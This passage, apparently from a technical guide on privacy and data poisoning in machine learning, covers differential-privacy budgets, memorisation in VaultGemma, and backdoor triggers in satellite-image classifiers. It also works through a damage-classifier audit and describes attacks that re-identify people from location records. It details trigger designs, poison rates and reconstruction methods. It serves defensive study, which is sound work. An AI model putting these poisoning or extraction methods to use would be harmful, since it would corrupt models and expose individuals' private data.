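At a false-positive rate (f) of 0.1%, ε = 2 limits the attack's true-positive rate to 7.39 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%. With ε = 8, the same formula gives 298%, which is no limit because the rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the households the attack doesn't flag gives a second limit, 1 − (1 − f) / e^ε, but for ε = 8 that is 99.97%.

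A household may care more about how sure the attacker can become that it is a member. The attacker's odds can rise by a factor of at most e^ε. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a region's 100,000 households had asked for an inspection, so the odds for any household start at 1 to 99.

| ε | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest possible certainty about a household that starts at 1% |
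|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

With ε = 2, an attacker working at that false-positive rate would get at most about seven correct names mixed with 99 wrong ones.

### The dispute over large budgets

Companies often use privacy budgets (ε) of 7 or more, at which the formal guarantee means almost nothing. Yet Lowy and colleagues cite experiments in which models with ε of 8 or more resisted the best membership attacks of the time. They attribute this to the definition of differential privacy, which assumes that the attacker knows every record except the one in question and that the dataset is the hardest possible one to protect.

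They considered an attacker who knows only that the training set is a random half of some larger group. Against this attacker, one basic private method, which picks an answer at random from a list but favours better answers, could protect as well with a privacy budget of 7.5 as it would with a budget of 0.1 against the all-knowing attacker. The attacker would be right at most 52.5% of the time about whether a record was in the data. This result applies to certain groups and to a small simulated problem, not to a neural network. The benefit was also smaller when the records differed more from one another, so an unusual house would gain the least protection.

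*Stolen Memories* (2019) attacked private models with access to their weights and was less reassuring, warning that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". The two positions are compatible. A large budget may well stop an outsider who sends pictures to a public service, but the agency can't prove that it will, and a better attack could succeed.

The case for a large privacy budget is weaker in a data supply chain, because it depends on the attacker knowing little about the other records. A partner agency knows its own share of the records exactly, and a hostile labeller can plant copies of the target record. The maker of a base model can even alter its weights to capture individual records, as Feng and Tramèr did.

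### How far the limit covers poisoning

If one record can't change the result much, one poisoned record can't either. Applying the definition once for each of k poisoned records gives, again ignoring δ,

P(bad result with k poisoned records) ≤ e^(kε) × P(bad result without them)

Suppose training on unpoisoned data has a 0.1% chance of producing a classifier that grades a certain collapsed school as undamaged. With ε = 2, one poisoned record could raise that chance to at most 0.74%, two to 5.5% and three to 40%. With four, the formula gives 298%, so it no longer limits the chance. For the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the formula multiplies the original chance by e^500. Limiting all 250 together to the effect that ε = 2 allows for one record would take an ε of 2 / 250 = 0.008, and a model trained with that much noise would learn very little.

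Voting among separately trained classifiers can withstand a dozen or more changes, so it suits the agency better when poisoning is the main worry.

The noise may still block more poison than the proof guarantees. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained the small language model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε of 13 or less, even 60 copies weren't enough. The formula guarantees no protection at those numbers. But the experiment used facts rather than backdoors, no attacker chose the wording, and noise that strong also stopped the model from learning true facts. The agency would have to test its own classifier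 with planted backdoors before relying on this effect.

### VaultGemma and the cost of privacy

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives its privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

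Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own processors, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. That comes to some 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset, for a very small model. The size of the batches explains much of this. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 × C in each of a billion directions, so its total length was about

0.614 × √1,000,000,000 × C ≈ 19,400 × C

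The clipped gradients in one of these batches can add up to at most 518,000 × C. In a batch of 5,000, they could add up to at most 5,000 × C, and the same noise would be about four times as long as that maximum. The comparison is crude, because noise does little harm in directions that hardly affect the output, but it fits the advice in *VaultGemma*, a post on Google's research blog. Based on their experiments, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would use without privacy.

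The table compares private models with ordinary ones. The first two rows come from the technical report. The other two come from Ramesh and colleagues, who had models write encyclopedia articles and used a program to check each claim against the real article.

| Test | Private | Not private | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions | VaultGemma: 11.2 | Gemma 3 1B: 39.8 | GPT-2 1.5B: 6.0 |
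| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | VaultGemma: 39.1 | Gemma 3 1B: 61.0 | GPT-2 1.5B: 47.9 |
| Correct claims in science articles | VaultGemma: 39.5% | Gemma 3 1B: 50.4% | GPT-2 1.5B: 39.1% |
| Correct claims in articles on recent AI | GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 16: 33.8%; with ε = 8: 31.6% | GPT-J fine-tuned normally: 37.7% | GPT-J before fine-tuning: 32.9% |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as an ordinary model from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with GPT-2, from 2019, broadly supports this, though GPT-2 does clearly better on HellaSwag. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which finished training before the articles were written. Gemma 3 also has a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between them.

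In the last row, private fine-tuning removed most or all of what the model would have gained from the new articles. The difference between ε = 16 and normal fine-tuning was not statistically significant on that set, but people who checked a sample of the claims also found more unsupported ones from the private model. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, so the model produces false statements where it lacks information. If the agency privately fine-tuned a language model on its inspectors' notes, the model might reveal less about real houses but describe more cracks that don't exist.

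### Whether VaultGemma memorised anything

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, although every earlier Gemma model showed some.

Diwan and colleagues tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in The Pile, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained with a similar recipe. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

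These results don't break the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a sequence that appeared seven times, the limit is 7 × 2 = 14, which gives a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million. The guarantee therefore gives very little protection to a phone number that appears on many web pages.

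They also don't establish how much VaultGemma memorised. Google hasn't confirmed that The Pile was in the training data, and a model can complete some passages just because they are predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text the model never trained on, which Diwan and colleagues didn't have. But predictability can't explain every case. In one, VaultGemma completed the second half of a cryptographic hash, which nobody could guess from the first half.

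### Private fine-tuning on a public base model

Most organisations can't afford to train a base model with differential privacy, so they download one trained without it and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues object that this leaves the original training data unprotected. The base model may already have memorised personal details from the web, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase them. Calling the result "private" could create a false sense of security.

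How serious this is depends on the base model. A model trained on satellite images that anyone can buy can reveal little about individuals, but a language model may have memorised names and addresses that people never expected to see in a chatbot. The agency can still make an honest promise to the households it inspected if it limits the promise to their inspection records. It also has to check that those records weren't in the base model's training data, because the guarantee wouldn't hold if they were.

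### Choosing a unit, a budget and an audit

The agency should choose the privacy unit and the privacy budget, ε, before it sees how accurate the private classifier is. Otherwise, it will be tempted to raise ε until the accuracy looks acceptable.

1. Apply the cheap measures, and decide whether anyone outside needs the weights or the scores at all.
2. Make the household the unit, and merge or remove repeated inspections so that each household counts once.
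3. Decide how certain an attacker may become, and calculate ε from that. To keep a household that starts at 1% from rising above 5%, the odds may grow from 1/99 to 5/95, a factor of 5.2, so ε = ln 5.2 ≈ 1.65.
4. Set δ well below one divided by the number of households, for example at one in a million for 20,000.
5. Tune the learning rate, C and batch size on public or invented data, because each trial on the real records uses up some of the budget.
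6. Freeze most of the base model and train only the last layers, which leaves fewer numbers to add noise to.
7. Use an established library, such as the one that Google describes in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, which includes tools for clipping, noise, accounting and auditing. Near and Darais compare writing this software to writing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong.
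8. Check accuracy separately for each district and building type, since the average can hide a large loss for a small group.

If the classifier is too inaccurate, the agency can collect more records, drop the private fields or restrict the model to its own staff. It could also choose a larger privacy budget, but it should tell households that it has only tested their protection against certain attacks and can no longer prove it.

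The membership audit can also reveal a fault in the software. Ignoring δ, the result of an attack implies that

ε ≥ ln(share of members flagged / share of non-members flagged)

An attack that finds 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% implies an ε of at least ln 20 ≈ 3. If the software reported 1.65, the difference may come from a fault in the clipping, the noise or the sampling, or from chance. In the audit described earlier, 0.1% would mean only three false alarms, so the true rate could easily be 0.3%, which would lower the estimate to about 1.9, close to the reported value. The agency would need more held-out records, or several hundred planted ones designed to be easy to detect, before it could conclude that the software was at fault. A low result doesn't prove that the software is correct either, because a stronger attack might find more members.

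For a language model, the audit should compare real notes with similar notes kept out of training, and report separately whether anyone could extract the real ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some passages from books but would produce them too rarely for anyone to extract them in a realistic number of attempts.

The published statement should give the unit of privacy, ε, δ and the data that the guarantee doesn't cover. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, also recommends that developers account for the privacy loss from tuning. The agency should keep a running total of ε. If it retrains on the same households every year with an ε of 1.65 each time, the total by simple addition would be 8.25 after five years, and the guarantee would mean almost nothing.

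## Case one: satellite images and maps

Systems like the disaster agency's damage classifier are unusually exposed to data poisoning. Only a handful of companies sell pictures sharp enough to show damage to a single house, so one compromised vendor could affect many users. Volunteers make many of the labels. The classifier is most useful in places that inspectors can't reach, so nobody can check its answers there. An attacker can also put a trigger on the ground, and the satellite will capture it in a genuine, correctly signed file.

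Before training, software corrects the pictures for the slope of the ground, combines a sharp greyscale image with a blurrier colour one, joins strips together, cuts the result into tiles and shrinks the tiles to the size the classifier accepts. F-Secure's *Threat modelling geospatial machine learning systems*, based on a 2021 study, explains how an attacker could exploit the shrinking. The attacker changes a few pixels in a picture of a full car park so that it looks half empty once shrunk. A labeller counts the cars at full size, so the model trains on a picture that doesn't match its label. In F-Secure's example, the program shrinks a picture from 2,048 × 1,294 pixels to 256 × 162. If it keeps one pixel in 64, the attacker needs to control only about 1.6% of the original pixels. F-Secure didn't train a poisoned model to test this.

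### Why a random test set misleads

Developers usually pick test pictures at random from the same collection as the training pictures. Neighbouring buildings tend to have the same roofs, soil and sunlight, and often appear in the same satellite pass. If 80% of the buildings go into training, the chance that a test building's four nearest neighbours are all left out of training is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The test therefore measures how well the classifier grades buildings next to ones it trained on.

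*Deep Learning from Space* (Brewer, 2022) reproduces an example from Cadamuro and colleagues, who graded the quality of Kenyan roads from satellite images. With five grades and a random split between training and test data, one of their networks was right 73% of the time. When they kept all the roads in each one-kilometre block together in either the training or the test set, its accuracy fell to 52%.

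Random splits also hide poisoned labels. If 30 of a district's 40 labels are false, as in the earlier example, a random fifth of the 40 includes about six false ones. A classifier that has learned the attacker's rule will predict those six false labels, and the test will count the predictions as correct. To avoid this, the agency has to hold out whole districts and get the test labels from a source other than the map.

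### Backdoors in satellite images

The first trigger that researchers tried on satellite pictures was an easily visible white square, 25 pixels wide. Brewer, Lin and Runfola put it in the corner of pictures from UC Merced, a set of aerial scenes such as harbours and car parks, and from a second collection showing roads of different quality. The attack succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on which classes it targeted, and they found existing defences generally ineffective. Each pixel in the UC Merced pictures covers 0.3 metres, so the square would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground, about the size of a large tarpaulin.

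Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, hid the trigger in a picture's broad areas of light and colour instead. A wavelet transform splits a picture into a coarse version and the fine details it leaves out. The simplest kind replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference. Pixels of 100 and 60 become an average of 80 and a detail of 20, and adding the detail to the average and subtracting it from the average restores the two pixels exactly.

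To plant the trigger, the attacker transforms both the original picture and a trigger picture, then mixes only the averages:

new average = 0.6 × original average + 0.4 × trigger average

Suppose the trigger picture has pixels of 120 and 200 in the same place, which average 160. The new average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 160 = 112. Putting back the original detail of 20 gives pixels of 132 and 92, which are brighter than before but still differ by 40, so the edge of a roof stays sharp. Mixing the pixels directly would give 108 and 116, and the edge would almost disappear. Dräger and colleagues used a more elaborate wavelet and applied it twice, so each mixed value covered a larger patch.

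They made one trigger image by averaging ten scenes from different classes and another by joining slices of ten scenes. They poisoned 30% of each training set and changed every poisoned label to the next class on the list. In the damage classifier, this would turn "none" into "minor" and "destroyed" into "none". At the same poison rate, they also tested Brewer's white square and a white diagonal pattern based on Gu and colleagues' early attack for comparison.

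In each cell of the table, the first number is the poisoned model's score on clean pictures, and the second is the share of triggered pictures or pixels it got wrong. Classification of whole scenes was done with the ResNet18 network on the UC Merced and AID datasets. Segmentation, which labels every pixel, was done with the U-Net network on the Vaihingen and Zurich datasets. The clean scores for segmentation are F1 scores, which combine missed pixels and false alarms.

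| Dataset | Clean score without poison | Diagonal pattern (Gu) | White square (Brewer) | Wavelet, averaged scenes | Wavelet, sliced scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 95.7 | 86.7 / 42.4% | 83.7 / 45.1% | 92.2 / 73.3% | 93.8 / 88.8% |
| AID | 94.7 | 93.4 / 92.5% | 93.1 / 93.6% | 91.7 / 96.2% | 93.6 / 97.6% |
| Vaihingen | 83.0 | 80.9 / 17.0% | 54.8 / 37.5% | 81.1 / 85.9% | 67.9 / 86.6% |
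| Zurich | 77.1 | 60.7 / 22.4% | 74.0 / 11.2% | 75.2 / 87.4% | 73.3 / 90.1% |

The visible triggers worked about twice as well on AID as on UC Merced, although the poison rate was the same. AID had 5,000 training pictures, of which 1,500 were poisoned, and UC Merced had 1,050, of which 315 were poisoned. That fits the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned pictures matters more than the rate, but the collections differ in other ways too. In segmentation, the visible triggers often did very little. Two other networks mislabelled about 16% of Vaihingen's pixels with either visible trigger, so U-Net's 17% may be close to its ordinary error rate. A segmentation model labels each pixel largely from its surroundings, which probably explains why a trigger spread over the whole picture works better than a patch.

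The results overstate the danger in some respects. Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, not just the answer the attacker chose. They also didn't report how often a clean model misjudges the same altered pictures, so some of the errors may come from the alteration itself. On UC Merced, mixing pixels directly worked about as well as using wavelets, so the wavelet step mainly hides the trigger. The sliced version still left faint horizontal bands.

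An attacker would have to poison 6,000 of the agency's 20,000 buildings to match the 30% rate, and then alter the files again when the classifier is in use. A map volunteer couldn't do that, but the imagery vendor or an intruder in its systems could.

Many satellites also record light that people can't see, so a reviewer who looks only at red, green and blue would miss a trigger confined to the infrared. Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, used pictures with 13 bands, each covering a different range of wavelengths, and put the trigger in only some of the bands. They poisoned 10% of the training pictures in each class and report that none of eight defences, including Neural Cleanse and activation clustering, stopped the attack. The attacker controlled the whole training process, so the result applies more to a base model or a model trained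 by an outside contractor than to one the agency trains itself.

Triggers on the ground are harder to make reliable than digital ones. *DETOUR* (2026), which deals with ordinary cameras, says a physical trigger must withstand changes in distance, viewing angle and position, and *BadDet+* (2026) cites evidence that digital triggers carry over poorly to real objects. A satellite's predictable height helps the attacker, but its tilt, the season, shadows and cloud all vary. In *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), Xu, Bai and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found viewing geometry and changes over time to be the main difficulties for physical attacks on finished models.

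### Satellite base models

Researchers have published few poisoning tests on satellite base models. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) covers backdoors that become active after fine-tuning, but in general image models. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) alters the inputs to finished models rather than their training data. The lack of tests is a problem because many people reuse the same few models. *Prithvi-Complimentary Adaptive Fusion Encoder (CAFE)* (2026) describes Prithvi, an open model from NASA and IBM, as one of the most popular for adapting to new tasks.

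The agency may not need a base model. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports a flood-mapping test in which Prithvi's earlier training improved the overlap between predicted and real floods by only 0.59 percentage points. The main benefit of that training was that Prithvi needed 126 labelled images instead of 252 to do well. If the agency has plenty of labels it trusts, it could train from random weights and avoid the risks of a base model, perhaps with little loss of accuracy.

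### Map vandalism, forged images and altered queries

In August 2018, Snapchat and several other apps showed New York City labelled with an antisemitic name. The apps used maps from Mapbox, which draws on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. Volunteers had removed the name from OpenStreetMap weeks earlier, but Mapbox had already collected the edit that added it. Mapbox said that its software had flagged the change and that a person had then let it through by mistake. Bad data can therefore remain in use after it is corrected at the source. The incident doesn't show that any model was trained on the false name. A subtler edit, such as a false damage label, would have drawn far less attention.

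Satellite images forged to deceive people are a separate problem from data poisoning, because a forged image poisons a model only if somebody adds it to a training set. In November 2014, Russian state television broadcast a supposed satellite picture of a fighter jet shooting at Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. Online investigators soon found that its background came from older Google Earth imagery. Image generators have since made such forgeries easier. In 2021, Bo Zhao and colleagues used one to produce convincing satellite images that combined the street layout of Tacoma, in the United States, with the look of another city.

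An attack from 2026 can also look like poisoning at first. Some systems find stored written descriptions that match a satellite picture, then give them to a language model to help it answer questions. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) added artificial cloud and haze to the query pictures. With one search model, the number of queries that brought up weather-related text among the top five results rose from 5 to 303 out of 700. With the other four models, the attack worked on 9% to 39% of queries. The attack changed only the query, so checks on stored data wouldn't detect it. An operator would do better to repeat the search with a picture from another day.

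### Checking the damage classifier

The agency has labels for 20,000 buildings in 20 districts, and landslides have cut off three of those districts. The results below are invented to show how the agency could work through the checks in order.

The agency hashes the vendor's 1,200 image tiles, the base model, a frozen copy of the map and the output of each processing step. Three tiles don't match the vendor's list, so the vendor resends them. The base model matches its makers' hash. Staff also enlarge a sample of the shrunken pictures and compare them with the originals, which would expose the car-park trick. To avoid Mapbox's mistake, the agency uses a month-old copy of the map and removes any edits that volunteers have since reversed.

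**Labels.** Inspectors visit 30 random buildings in each of the 17 districts they can reach, and the agency keeps these buildings out of the training data. In 16 districts, the map disagrees with the inspectors on 24 of 480 buildings, or 5%. In the remaining district, it disagrees on 11 of 30. If errors were independent and the rate were 5% everywhere, the chance of 11 or more in a given district would be about one in ten million.

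In nine of the 11 cases, the map label is "none" where the inspector found a badly damaged house. This could be sabotage, but an aftershock between the satellite picture and the visit would produce the same mismatch. Staff check a second vendor's pictures, taken the same day as the first vendor's, and find that seven of the nine houses had already collapsed. Two map accounts supplied most of the false labels. The agency discards all 180 labels from those accounts and has its own staff grade the buildings.

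Staff also look for a feature that the 180 pictures share. A labeller can't add a trigger to a picture, but can mislabel only houses with, for example, blue roofs, so that a blue roof becomes the trigger. Staff find no shared feature.

The agency trains 20 trial classifiers, leaving one district out of each, and compares each classifier's predictions for the missing district with the map's labels. This can reveal coordinated false labels that an ordinary label check would miss, because the classifier never trained on that district's labels. Average agreement is 76%, compared with 88% on a random split, and the agency should report 76% as its estimate of agreement in a new region.

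In one of the cut-off districts, agreement is only 59%. Two staff members grade 150 buildings there from the second vendor's pictures, without seeing the map or the classifier's answers, and their grades mostly match the map's. The district has many mud-brick houses, which the trial classifier grades badly. The labels seem sound, but the agency now has another reason not to rely on the classifier in districts with unfamiliar buildings.

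**Triggers.** The agency tests private copies of the training set and finds that 30 pictures with a harmless coloured mark don't create a backdoor, but 100 do. The two suspect accounts controlled more than 100 labels, so the agency limits new accounts to 20 buildings until someone reviews their work. It then searches the finished classifier for small patterns that force it to give a particular grade, checking each grade in turn, and finds nothing suspicious.

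It also pastes tarpaulins of several colours, sizes and angles onto 300 pictures of destroyed houses. Hardly any of the grades change to "none". Tarpaulins are a poor trigger for this attacker because people put them on damaged roofs after real earthquakes, so clean examples teach the classifier to associate tarpaulins with damage. Fewer clean examples would counteract an unusual painted shape.

The agency plants backdoors in 20 copies of the classifier to see what these tests can detect. The tests detect all five backdoors that use a small bright patch, three of the five that use an object on the roof, one of the five that use the infrared band, and none of the five that change broad tones as the wavelet attack does.

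The inspectors' sample includes 120 destroyed houses, and the finished classifier doesn't give any of them the damage grade "none". It probably makes that error on fewer than 3 in 120 (2.5%) of similar houses without a trigger. The agency can't apply this figure to the cut-off districts, and it can't rule out a tone-based backdoor from the vendor or an unfamiliar one in the base model. On this evidence, it could reasonably use the grades to decide where to send inspectors first, but it shouldn't refuse anyone relief without having a person look at the house.

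### What a wrong answer costs

In disaster response, a false "none" may delay urgent help. Teams on the ground will usually discover the mistake, but it will take longer in remote places. The agency can reduce the risk by using some early visits to check randomly chosen buildings that the classifier graded as undamaged.

Arms-control monitoring is more difficult because the country under observation controls the ground and can often keep inspectors out. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025), a conference abstract without experiments, lists data poisoning among four threats to this work. Known examples of a particular kind of weapons site are also scarce. If a detector trains on 60 examples, six false ones make up 10% of the class. Analysts may look only at places the detector flags, so they might never see a site it misses. If one of 50,000 unflagged images showed a hidden site, checking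 1,000 at random would give only a 2% chance of finding it.

An insurance policyholder owns the roof and profits from a grade of "destroyed". An insurer can send someone to inspect a large claim, which makes the fraud risky, but it loses that protection if it pays automatically based on the satellite grade. If 50 houses with the same painted shape each received $40,000, the insurer would lose $2 million before anyone visited.

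Comparing images from two companies' satellites helps detect altered files in all three fields, because an attacker would have to alter both companies' images in the same way. The agency should check that the second company isn't reselling images from the first company's satellite. Free images with pixels ten metres wide can confirm a flood or a large new building but not a cracked house.

A second satellite doesn't help if the false information is in the labels or the base model. It will photograph the same trigger on the ground, so the same classifier may give the same wrong answer for both pictures. F-Secure suggests comparing models built on different base models, which would help against a backdoor in one base model, but not against poisoned labels used to train both classifiers. If two such classifiers disagreed on 9% of the agency's 20,000 buildings, staff would have 1,800 pictures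 to check, about three days' work for two people.

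## Case two: location records

Almost every location record contains something private, unlike most satellite pictures. Phones and car navigation systems log where they are and when, and companies train models on those logs to forecast traffic, recommend restaurants or predict where a user will go next. An attacker could poison these models too, but the greater risk is that someone recovers a person's movements from the model or from data the company publishes.

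### Why removing names is not enough

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's position hourly, to the nearest antenna. Four known times and places were enough to single out 95% of the people. Someone who knows when a colleague was at the office, at a concert and at two restaurants can therefore probably find that colleague's entry in a file without names and read the rest of the entry.

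Critics replied that more people would share the same four points in a larger dataset, and one estimate put the unique share at about 1% among some 20 million people. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that the share falls much more slowly. Four points singled out 98% of a million people in their data, and their statistical model gives 93% for 60 million. They also derived a minimum that depends less on the model, which for 60 million people is only 22% with four points but 87% with five.

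Routines make people easier to follow. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals* found that the positions of about 20 WiFi routers per person were enough to locate a group of students 90% of the time. The places people visit also reveal personal details. According to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a person's two most visited places are probably home and work, and the third is likely to be a school, kindergarten or shopping mall. A weekly stop at a dialysis clinic suggests an illness. Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attack on Differential Private Trajectory Protection Mechanisms*, cite a case in which practising Muslims could be identified from taxi records because their breaks matched prayer times.

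### Working backwards from a prediction

Keeping location records on the user's phone doesn't necessarily keep them private. Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen (2021), in *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, studied services that give each user a personal model. The provider trains a general model on volunteers' movements, then each user's phone trains a copy further on that user's history. The provider never receives the history, but it can query the personal model and see a confidence score for every location. If it also knows where the user is now, it can work out where they were before.

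The model in the experiment predicts a student's next building from the building, arrival time, duration and day of the week of the last two stays. The attacker tries possible earlier stays and favours those from which the model predicts the student's current building with high confidence. The attacker also weights the candidates by how often the student visits each place, as in the warfarin attack.

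Trying every combination for 100 students took 82 hours. The attacker can save time by assuming that each stay begins when the previous one ends. If a student reached the library at 11:00 after 50 minutes somewhere else, that earlier stay began at 10:10, so the attacker doesn't need to try other arrival times. With this assumption, the attack took about 41 minutes.

The data came from a university's WiFi network between September and November 2019. Atrey and colleagues trained the general model on 200 students and made personal models for another 100. The attacker's top three guesses included the true earlier building about 78% of the time. An attacker who knew nothing about either earlier stay did as well as one who knew about a single stay. The attack worked less well when the model predicted individual WiFi access points instead of buildings, although the paper's introduction states the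 opposite. At the building level, the models that predicted students' movements most accurately tended to leak the most.

The paper doesn't compare the 78% with how often an attacker would be right by naming each student's three most visited buildings without using the model. Students spend most of their time in one place, so this guess might account for a good part of the result.

The proposed defence, Pelican, trains the personal model on the phone and makes its confidence scores extreme. It divides the model's raw scores by a small secret number, called the temperature, before converting them to percentages. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 would normally become 67%, 24% and 9%. With a temperature of 0.1, they become 99.995%, 0.0045% and practically zero. The order stays the same, so the predictions are just as accurate. Pelican reduced the attack's success by up to 75%. Personal training took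 six or seven seconds per user on a low-powered computer.

The drawback is that the service can no longer distinguish a near-certain prediction from a doubtful one. The defence also depends on how precisely the service reports its scores. If it keeps enough decimal places to preserve their order, an attacker can take logarithms and recover the original gaps between scores, scaled by one unknown factor, the temperature. If it rounds the scores, the second and third choices may both become zero, which removes the ranking. Atrey and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who takes logarithms. They also suggest running the finished model only on the phone, which is safer because the provider can't query it at will.

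### Which journeys a model memorises

A general model trained on many people can also store individual journeys. A canary test works for a door code planted in a language model's training data, because the model could not predict the code without memorising it. But a mobility model has to learn where people live and work to predict their commutes, so a high score for a real journey might reflect either memorisation or good prediction.

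Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, tried to separate the two in an audit from August 2026. They compared each training journey with unseen journeys by people who moved in a similar way but in different places. If the real journey is an eight-kilometre commute to the north-east, the comparison journeys have roughly the same shape and timing elsewhere. The auditors then ranked the real journey among them by how likely the model found it:

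preference = rank of the real journey / number of comparison journeys

A journey that ranks fifth against 100 others scores 0.05. If the model treated all these journeys alike, about a tenth of the training journeys would score 0.1 or less. The table shows the results for a standard sequence model trained on 2,000 three-day journeys from each dataset.

| Dataset | Next locations predicted correctly | Training journeys scoring 0.1 or less |
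|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, phone antennas | 89.7% | 67% |
| Shanghai, phone antennas | 73.2% | 21.8% |
| Japanese city, 500-metre squares | 18.2% | 88.9% |

In the Japanese result, the model predicts badly but still assigns much higher probability to the journeys it trained on than to the comparison journeys. Part of this gap may have nothing to do with memorizing a person's movements. The dataset covers about 31,000 squares, so many comparison journeys probably pass through squares that never appeared in the 2,000 training journeys, and the model would give those journeys a low probability anyway. A firmer test would score the same journeys with a second model trained without them.

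In Shenzhen, the model memorised people with fixed routines most. These people, 9.5% of the sample, stay put for long periods and return to the same places. The quarter who moved around most freely were the least affected. In the Japanese data, most people's movements varied a great deal but the model still memorised them widely, so irregular movement does not guarantee privacy.

The model memorised whole patterns of places more strongly than pairs of home and work. It hardly memorised most four-hour stretches, except mainly some in the morning and late evening. Using a smaller model didn't help, as one of the smallest networks had the highest average exposure in Shenzhen. Kouam and colleagues also planted a random journey as a canary, but its score didn't match how strongly each model had memorised real people. A supplier that reports only a canary test could therefore seriously overstate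 or understate how much its model has memorised about real people.

The auditors tested whether memorised journeys are easier to recover by giving a simulated attacker the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day journey and counting the attempts needed to recover the rest. Strongly memorised journeys generally took fewer attempts in the Shanghai dataset, but the link was weaker in some other datasets. The test does not estimate how many journeys a real attacker would recover.

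Kouam and colleagues also expect strongly memorised journeys to be easier to detect by membership inference, which relies on a similar gap in likelihood. The argument is sensible, but they didn't run the membership attack.

They also leave open how to separate popular places from personal routines. A high score can come from predicting that people will be at the central station at 8:10, which is a pattern of the city, or from predicting a trip from one quiet street to a small clinic every Tuesday, which is probably one patient's routine. An auditor can retrain the model without one person's records and check whether it still makes the same prediction. If it does, other people's journeys were enough to produce it.

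### Leaks from published data

Some well-known location leaks involve no model of the original data. Buchholz and colleagues attacked journeys that a data owner had published after adding noise for differential privacy. To undo this, the attacker adds the same kind of noise to journeys from another source and trains a neural network to recover those journeys from the noisy versions. This works because real cars follow roads, whereas the noisy routes zigzag across fields and rivers.

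One of the two noise methods tested picks a random distance and direction for each step. On taxi journeys in Beijing, the attack cut the average distance from the true route by at least 68% at every privacy budget tested. When the network had trained on a different collection of journeys, the reduction was still about 61%. When the collection, noise method and privacy budget used in training all differed from those of the target data, results ranged from failure to a 66% reduction.

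A large percentage cut in error can still leave a route far from its true position. If noise moved a route ten kilometres on average, a 68% cut would leave it 3.2 kilometres off, which reveals the district but not the address. That may be enough for some attackers. This noise method was designed to hide ships from pirates, who need only get within sight of them. With the simpler method, which adds noise directly to the coordinates, the attack cut the error by over 80% at strong privacy settings. Noise that strong can move points outside the city, so some of the improvement may come from moving them back to Beijing.

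Buchholz and colleagues stress that the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy still holds under the attack. However, it may cover much less than readers assume. They describe two ways to define a record, either as a whole journey or as a single location within one. If each location has a privacy budget of 0.1, simple addition gives a journey of 50 locations a budget of 5, which lets an attacker's odds change by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148. A person with many journeys has even less protection.

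Adding noise to each point separately also leaves a pattern that an attacker can exploit. If a parked car sends 25 readings with independent noise, averaging them cuts the typical error to a fifth. In the experiment, Buchholz and colleagues scaled the noise to 16.5 kilometres, the farthest a taxi could drive between two readings. Noise on that scale is better suited to hiding one move between readings than a driver's movements over a whole week.

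The Strava heatmap is a different kind of publication leak, because it showed only the combined activity of people who recorded runs and bicycle rides with the fitness app. In 2018, people realised that the map revealed the locations of military bases in conflict zones and how people moved around them (Subramanian and Jain, 2026, *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*). Nobody had to query a model or identify a runner. Even differential privacy for each person might not have helped, since it hides the effect of one runner but not of 50 who use the same loop. Strava would have had to leave those areas off the map.

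### Proposals for geospatial base models

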